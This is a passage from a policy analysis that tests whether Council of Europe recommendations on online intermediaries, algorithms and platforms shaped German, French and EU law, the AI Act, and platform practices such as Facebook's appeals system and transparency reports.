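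### Whether reporting would weaken the texts

Defenders of soft law can reply that the flexibility Polakiewicz values makes it easier for governments to agree. If stricter follow-up made governments account for every guideline, they might insist on fewer and vaguer ones. Critics have a similar worry about the Court's use of soft law.

It is plausible that stricter monitoring would lead governments to weaken the texts, but there is little direct evidence for this, and the recent texts are mild evidence against it. The 2020 and 2026 recommendations, in which the ministers tightened the reporting clause, also contain some of their strongest language and their most detailed demands on platforms. Delegates softened the guidance note on generative AI even though it has much less authority than a recommendation, so governments evidently resist firm wording even when they have little to fear from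 it.

A weakness of this comparison is that governments may have accepted the reporting clauses because they expected nobody to enforce them. Governments would find it harder to accept an independent review that named the states falling short, and they might well draft more cautiously as a result. This has not yet been tested with any of the texts on algorithms and platforms.

Monitoring matters less to governments outside Europe because the CDMSI has no authority over them. If they use the 2026 text as a model, as Bennett hopes in Tech Policy Press, monitoring would help them mainly by showing which provisions work.

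The next real test for member states is the April 2030 deadline in the online safety recommendation. The CDMSI's current terms of reference expire at the end of 2027, so the ministers will have to provide for that work in a later mandate. The CDMSI can propose this itself, because under a recent rule change steering committees draft the proposals for their own future terms of reference. Previously, the organisation only consulted them. The CDMSI could also propose a review of the 2018 and 2020 recommendations.

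## What can be traced in national law and platform practice

Supporters and critics of the recommendations mostly agree on who adopted what and when, but they disagree about what the recommendations caused. A recommendation probably influenced a law if it came before the law, the law's drafters cited it, and no other source explains the provision equally well.

Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because two organisations can develop similar rules in parallel. In the 1980s, the European Community, the EU's forerunner, prepared a directive on cross-border television while the Council of Europe prepared a convention on it. Umek and van Drunen, in *European Media Policy Grounded in Fundamental Rights*, note that the two texts converged in the topics they covered and to some extent in wording, although the Community started from the common market and the Council of Europe from the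 free flow of information.

The test will miss some real influence. A civil servant may take an idea from a recommendation and never mention it, and the idea could nearly always have come from another source, if only the Convention itself. When a law fails the test, the recommendation's influence is unproven but still possible.

### What people told evaluators in 2018

The main early evidence is an external evaluation of the Council of Europe's work on freedom of expression from 2014 to 2018, which it commissioned from the consultancy Blomeyer & Sanz (Council of Europe, 2019). The evaluators studied Georgia, Montenegro, Poland, Serbia, Ukraine and Tunisia (which is not a member state) and listed 103 interviews. They reported that people considered the organisation's standard-setting effective. Interviewees said that officials tend to respect the standards when writing laws, that some governments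 ask for legal advice on complying with them, and that ombudspersons and civil society groups use them to judge their own governments.

The evaluators also asked where the Council of Europe had been most effective in each country. Of the 82 respondents, 24 per cent chose strengthening legislation and regulations, and 22 per cent chose raising awareness of obligations and good practices. Respondents could pick only one answer, so these figures can be used to rank the organisation's achievements but not to measure their size.

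A separate question dealt with themes. On freedom of expression on the internet, the theme closest to algorithms and platforms, 39 of 72 people said the organisation had contributed "much" or "very much" to improvements. For legal guarantees of free expression, 51 of 72 did. Another 19 people had no view on the internet question. (The evaluators labelled these figures as percentages, but each row adds up to between 71 and 73, so they are almost certainly head counts.)

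The evaluators thought the main obstacles were the organisation's limited resources and some governments' lack of political will. About a third of the 75 people who answered a question on this blamed insufficiently motivated decision-makers, and 21 per cent blamed ineffective institutions. Only 7 per cent thought the main obstacle was law that fell short of international standards. If the respondents were right, a recommendation could change a statute without solving most of the problem.

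These are all opinions about the Council of Europe as a whole, including the Court and the organisation's projects in each country. The interviews began eleven weeks after the ministers adopted the 2018 recommendation on intermediaries, and the evaluation appeared more than a year before the 2020 recommendation on algorithms. The evaluation therefore provides almost no evidence about either recommendation.

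The evaluators had firmer evidence about the Court's judgments. They examined 31 entries on freedom of expression cases in the ministers' annual reports and found that 18 recorded a change to a law or regulation. Some entries covered the same case in successive years. The evaluators had no comparable record for recommendations.

Umek and van Drunen cite a more recent sign of progress, a 2024 study that found member states had moved their laws closer to the 2022 recommendation on hate speech. But the study is a compilation of promising practices, so it leaves out governments that did nothing. A government can also bring its law into line with a recommendation for unrelated reasons.

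### Removal deadlines in Germany, France and the EU

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2* (2018) warns against "inappropriately short timeframes" for acting on notices. This guideline is specific enough to trace through several laws, although the ministers do not say how many hours would be too few. They also ask states to assess a law's impact on human rights before adopting it and to keep penalties proportionate, since excessive penalties, like short deadlines, can lead companies to remove legal content.

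| Law | Deadline for platforms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act (2017) | 24 hours after a complaint for manifestly illegal content; usually seven days for other illegal content | Germany repealed most of it in 2024, when it adapted its law to the DSA |
| France's Avia law (2020) | 24 hours after a complaint for several kinds of manifestly illegal content; one hour after an official request for terrorist content and child sexual abuse images | The Constitutional Council struck down these deadlines before they took effect |
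| The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) | No fixed number of hours for ordinary notices | In force |

The German parliament passed its law in June 2017, just over eight months before the ministers adopted the recommendation, so the recommendation cannot have shaped the original deadlines. It is more plausible that the law influenced the recommendation, because the Council of Europe's experts were still drafting in 2017, when critics were attacking the law for encouraging platforms to delete too much.

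When Germany revised the law in 2021, it gave users a way to have a platform's decision reviewed but kept both deadlines. The government may not have considered them "inappropriately short", and the ministers' wording was vague enough for it to argue this. The recommendation did not lead Germany to drop the deadlines, which disappeared only when a binding EU law superseded the German rules.

France is a clearer case of a legislature going against the guideline. Two years after the ministers' warning, the National Assembly gave platforms 24 hours to remove content, with a heavy fine for a single failure. In June 2020 the Constitutional Council found that these rules were bound to encourage platforms to remove posts whether or not they were manifestly illegal. That is very close to the ministers' reasoning, but the Council relied on the protection of free expression in the 1789 Declaration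 of the Rights of Man. Since 1975 it has declined to review statutes for compliance with treaties, let alone with recommendations. French politicians or campaigners may have used the recommendation in the debate, but the ruling can be explained without it.

The DSA meets the condition on timing, since the European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Services Act* (2020), in December of that year. It also resembles the ministers' 2018 recommendation in requiring platforms to handle notices promptly and carefully without setting a general deadline in hours. But EU legislators already had their own model in the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which protected a hosting company from liability if it acted "expeditiously" once it knew of illegal content. The recommendation uses the same word, so the ministers were probably following EU law on this point.

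Umek and van Drunen find no direct link to Council of Europe standards in the Digital Services Act. Ten weeks before the European Commission proposed the act, the European Parliament's civil liberties committee set out what it wanted from the new law in *Rapport sur la législation relative aux services numériques* (2020). The committee urged companies to act diligently and proportionately to avoid removing lawful content, a concern the Council of Europe's ministers had also raised. The sources listed at the start of the report include the Commission's recommendation of 1 March 2018 on illegal content, but not the recommendation that the ministers adopted six days later.

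This omission is more significant than it would be in a national parliament because the EU agreed, in a non-binding 2007 memorandum with the Council of Europe, to cite relevant Council of Europe norms in its documents. The committee did cite the Convention, stating that removal systems without due process are contrary to Article 10. This suggests that its members relied on the Council of Europe for the binding right and on EU law for the detailed rules. A reference to the 2018 recommendation may yet be found in the Commission's preparatory papers, but the 2000 directive would still be enough to explain the absence of a fixed deadline.

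EU legislators have no general objection to short deadlines. In 2021 they gave platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order, and Umek and van Drunen note that the later regulation on political advertising also contains time limits. The terrorist content rule does not clearly contradict the ministers' guideline, because it applies to orders from an authority rather than notices from users. But it makes it harder to argue that the guideline changed the EU's general attitude to short deadlines.

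### Impact assessments and the AI Act

The 2020 recommendation's main tool, the human rights impact assessment, has a counterpart in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Once the act's rules on high-risk systems apply, public bodies and some private companies will have to assess the effects of many such systems on fundamental rights before first using them. The Commission did not include this duty in its 2021 proposal, and the European Parliament pressed for it during the negotiations.

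Here too the recommendation came first and the AI Act's impact assessment closely resembles what it asked for, but there are other plausible sources. EU data protection law has required impact assessments for risky uses of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act explicitly ties the new assessment to that older one. The Act also leaves out some of what the ministers had asked for. Organisations must notify a supervisory authority of the results, but they do not need independent experts to review the assessment. More of the recommendation's distinctive features would probably have survived if it had been the main model. Proving a smaller contribution would require evidence from the negotiating record, such as an amendment whose author cited the recommendation.

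### Where EU legislators did name the Council of Europe

The best-documented influence on EU law concerns broadcasters. The preamble to the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) calls on member states to protect the independence of public service media by "building on the international standards developed by the Council of Europe". It does not name a particular text, but in the proposal for the law, *European Media Freedom Act* (2022), the European Commission described its proposal as "in line with" a 2012 recommendation on how public service media should be governed.

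"In line with" indicates compatibility, not origin. Umek and van Drunen report the stronger wording that the proposal "builds on" this recommendation and another on media pluralism, and they find several provisions similar or equivalent to the ministers' guidelines. Before this act, EU law had dealt with public broadcasters mainly through state aid rules and a treaty protocol on their funding. The only other serious candidate for a source is the European Court of Human Rights, which had considered states' duties towards public broadcasters in *Manole and Others v. Moldova* (2009). But in that case the Court used the Council of Europe's soft law as an aid to interpretation. The act therefore meets the test about as well as any law is likely to.

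EU legislators borrowed selectively, however. They kept a definition of media that depends on a professional, commercial service, whereas the Council of Europe prefers to define media by their contribution to the public interest. The part of the preamble on how very large platforms should treat media companies' content refers only to other EU laws. Hungary has asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the act, and the case was still pending in January 2026, according to Liberties' *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026).

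Other explicit links are rare and mostly minor. EU legislators cite Council of Europe instruments in the political advertising regulation to help define a "political actor", and a recommendation on whistleblowers in the preamble to the 2019 whistleblower directive. The Court of Justice occasionally uses such texts too. In a 2020 judgment on asylum seekers in Hungary, it used a 2003 recommendation to define "detention", because the EU directive at issue drew partly on that recommendation. Because these citations are so scarce, Umek and van Drunen think judges probably choose the texts for convenience rather than out of a deliberate preference for Council of Europe standards.

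Umek and van Drunen see more room for influence when regulators apply the DSA. The largest platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to media pluralism, but the law does not specify which measures are adequate in a given case. The Council of Europe has detailed guidance on several of these risks, which the Commission could use when judging a platform's efforts. Umek and van Drunen present this as an opportunity, but they doubt that officials enforcing EU law always know the standards well. A Commission decision that relied on a recommendation to find a platform's measures inadequate would be strong evidence of influence on both law and conduct.

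### Ukraine, the Western Balkans and Switzerland

The DSA remains a rival explanation even outside the EU, where it does not apply directly, because Ukraine and most of the Western Balkans want to join the Union and are adapting their laws to it. Council of Europe experts advised on Ukraine's media law of December 2022, for example, but the European Commission had also made a new media law one of its conditions after Ukraine became a candidate for membership.

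The 2019 evaluation suggests that Council of Europe and EU influence often work together. EU officials used Council of Europe standards in accession talks, and people interviewed in the six countries said governments often needed an outside incentive, such as EU membership, before they acted. A recommendation may therefore supply the content of a reform while the EU supplies the reason to pass it. In such a case the recommendation has some effect, but that does not show it would have worked alone.

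The Council of Europe's projects in individual countries should provide the clearest evidence of the recommendations' influence. The CDMSI's secretariat told the evaluators that this work is largely based on the recommendations. An expert may identify a clause in a draft law that conflicts with a recommendation, and the ministry may then rewrite it. But projects covered fewer than a fifth of the member states, and interviewees complained that the organisation often "stops mid-way". They said it helps ministry officials produce a good draft but then has little influence over what parliament does with it. Showing an effect would require comparing the draft before the advice, the draft after it and the law that parliament passed.

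Translation is a much weaker form of evidence. In October 2018 the Court's database held 173 documents on Article 10 in Ukrainian and 103 in Macedonian, but only three in Dutch. These counts don't show that Ukraine and North Macedonia protected free expression better than the Netherlands. They cover Court documents, but the same caution applies to translated recommendations. A translation shows that officials, judges and campaigners can read a text. It can also matter who produces it, because some of the evaluators' interviewees had come across selective translations by people with a political agenda.

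Switzerland is a better test of the recommendations' influence because it is not seeking EU membership. In October 2025 its government opened a consultation on a draft law for large communication platforms and search engines, but it had announced in 2023 that the draft should follow the DSA where that made sense. A Swiss provision that the DSA lacks would be good evidence of the recommendations' influence if legislators named a Council of Europe text as the reason for it.

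### Borrowing from EU law

By 2026 the ministers were themselves drawing heavily on EU law. Besides the heavier duties for large platforms, Bennett points in Tech Policy Press to limited liability for intermediaries and the ban on general monitoring, two basic protections also found in the DSA. Bennett also points to the expectation in EU and UK law that large platforms cooperate with researchers.

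The ban on general monitoring shows how circular influence can be. EU legislators adopted it in 2000, the Council of Europe's ministers recommended it in 2018, EU legislators kept it in the DSA in 2022, and the ministers repeated it in 2026. Anyone who compared only the 2018 recommendation with the DSA might think the ministers had influenced the EU.

Borrowing also results from how the texts are drafted. The Commission can propose wording in the CDMSI, and EU governments have good reason to resist any guideline that conflicts with law they must apply at home. The EU can also stop work on a text. In 2009 the Council of Europe began revising its television convention to match newer EU rules, but negotiations stopped after the Commission asserted that the EU had exclusive competence over most of the subject.

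A recommendation that repeats EU law may still be useful to the 19 member states outside the EU, because it offers them similar principles without asking them to copy an EU regulation. But the overlap makes the recommendation's influence almost impossible to detect in the 27 EU states, because when governments report on the 2026 recommendation in 2030, those states will be able to list many measures that the Digital Services Act (DSA) required anyway.

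### Platform practice

The Council of Europe has also tried to reach companies directly. In November 2017 it exchanged letters with technology and telecommunications companies, including Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and with several industry associations, to set up a partnership on human rights online. A little over a year later, the evaluators cited the partnership as an example of cooperation with the private sector. They identified no company rule that had changed because of it, though it was still very new. Bennett also gives no example of a company acting on an earlier recommendation.

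As with laws, the timing of a platform's changes can wrongly suggest that a recommendation caused them. In April 2018, seven weeks after the ministers adopted the recommendation on intermediaries, Facebook published its moderators' internal guidelines and expanded users' right to appeal when it removed a post. Both steps fit the recommendation, and Facebook was already a partner of the Council of Europe. But seven weeks is very little time for a company to design and launch an appeals process, even if it had seen earlier drafts of the recommendation. Facebook said it wanted users to understand its limits on what they could post and experts to give it feedback. It was also under intense public pressure over its handling of personal data, and the German law had just taken full effect.

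Transparency reports are also hard to attribute to the Council of Europe. Google began publishing figures on government requests in 2010, eight years before the ministers recommended regular reports. Germany and then the EU later made reports on content moderation compulsory. In 2019 German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for understating the number of complaints in one of its reports. Companies face no such penalty for ignoring a recommendation. A report published under such a law is evidence of compliance with that law, even if its contents match what the ministers recommended.

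A recommendation's influence on companies would be easier to recognise if a company cited it when changing a policy that no law required it to change. Decisions of the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, could also provide evidence. The Board mainly assesses Meta's decisions against United Nations standards, especially the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. If it cited a Council of Europe text, researchers would still have to check whether the citation affected the Board's decision and whether Meta then changed its rules.

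Member states outside the EU again offer the fairest comparison. Suppose a platform let users in Switzerland or Serbia appeal to an independent body, as the ministers recommended in 2026, before either country required it. The platform might be following the recommendation, or it might be extending a system it had built for users in the EU, who can already take disputes to certified bodies outside the company under the DSA. Researchers would need the platform's own explanation, or records from the partnership, to determine which was the reason.
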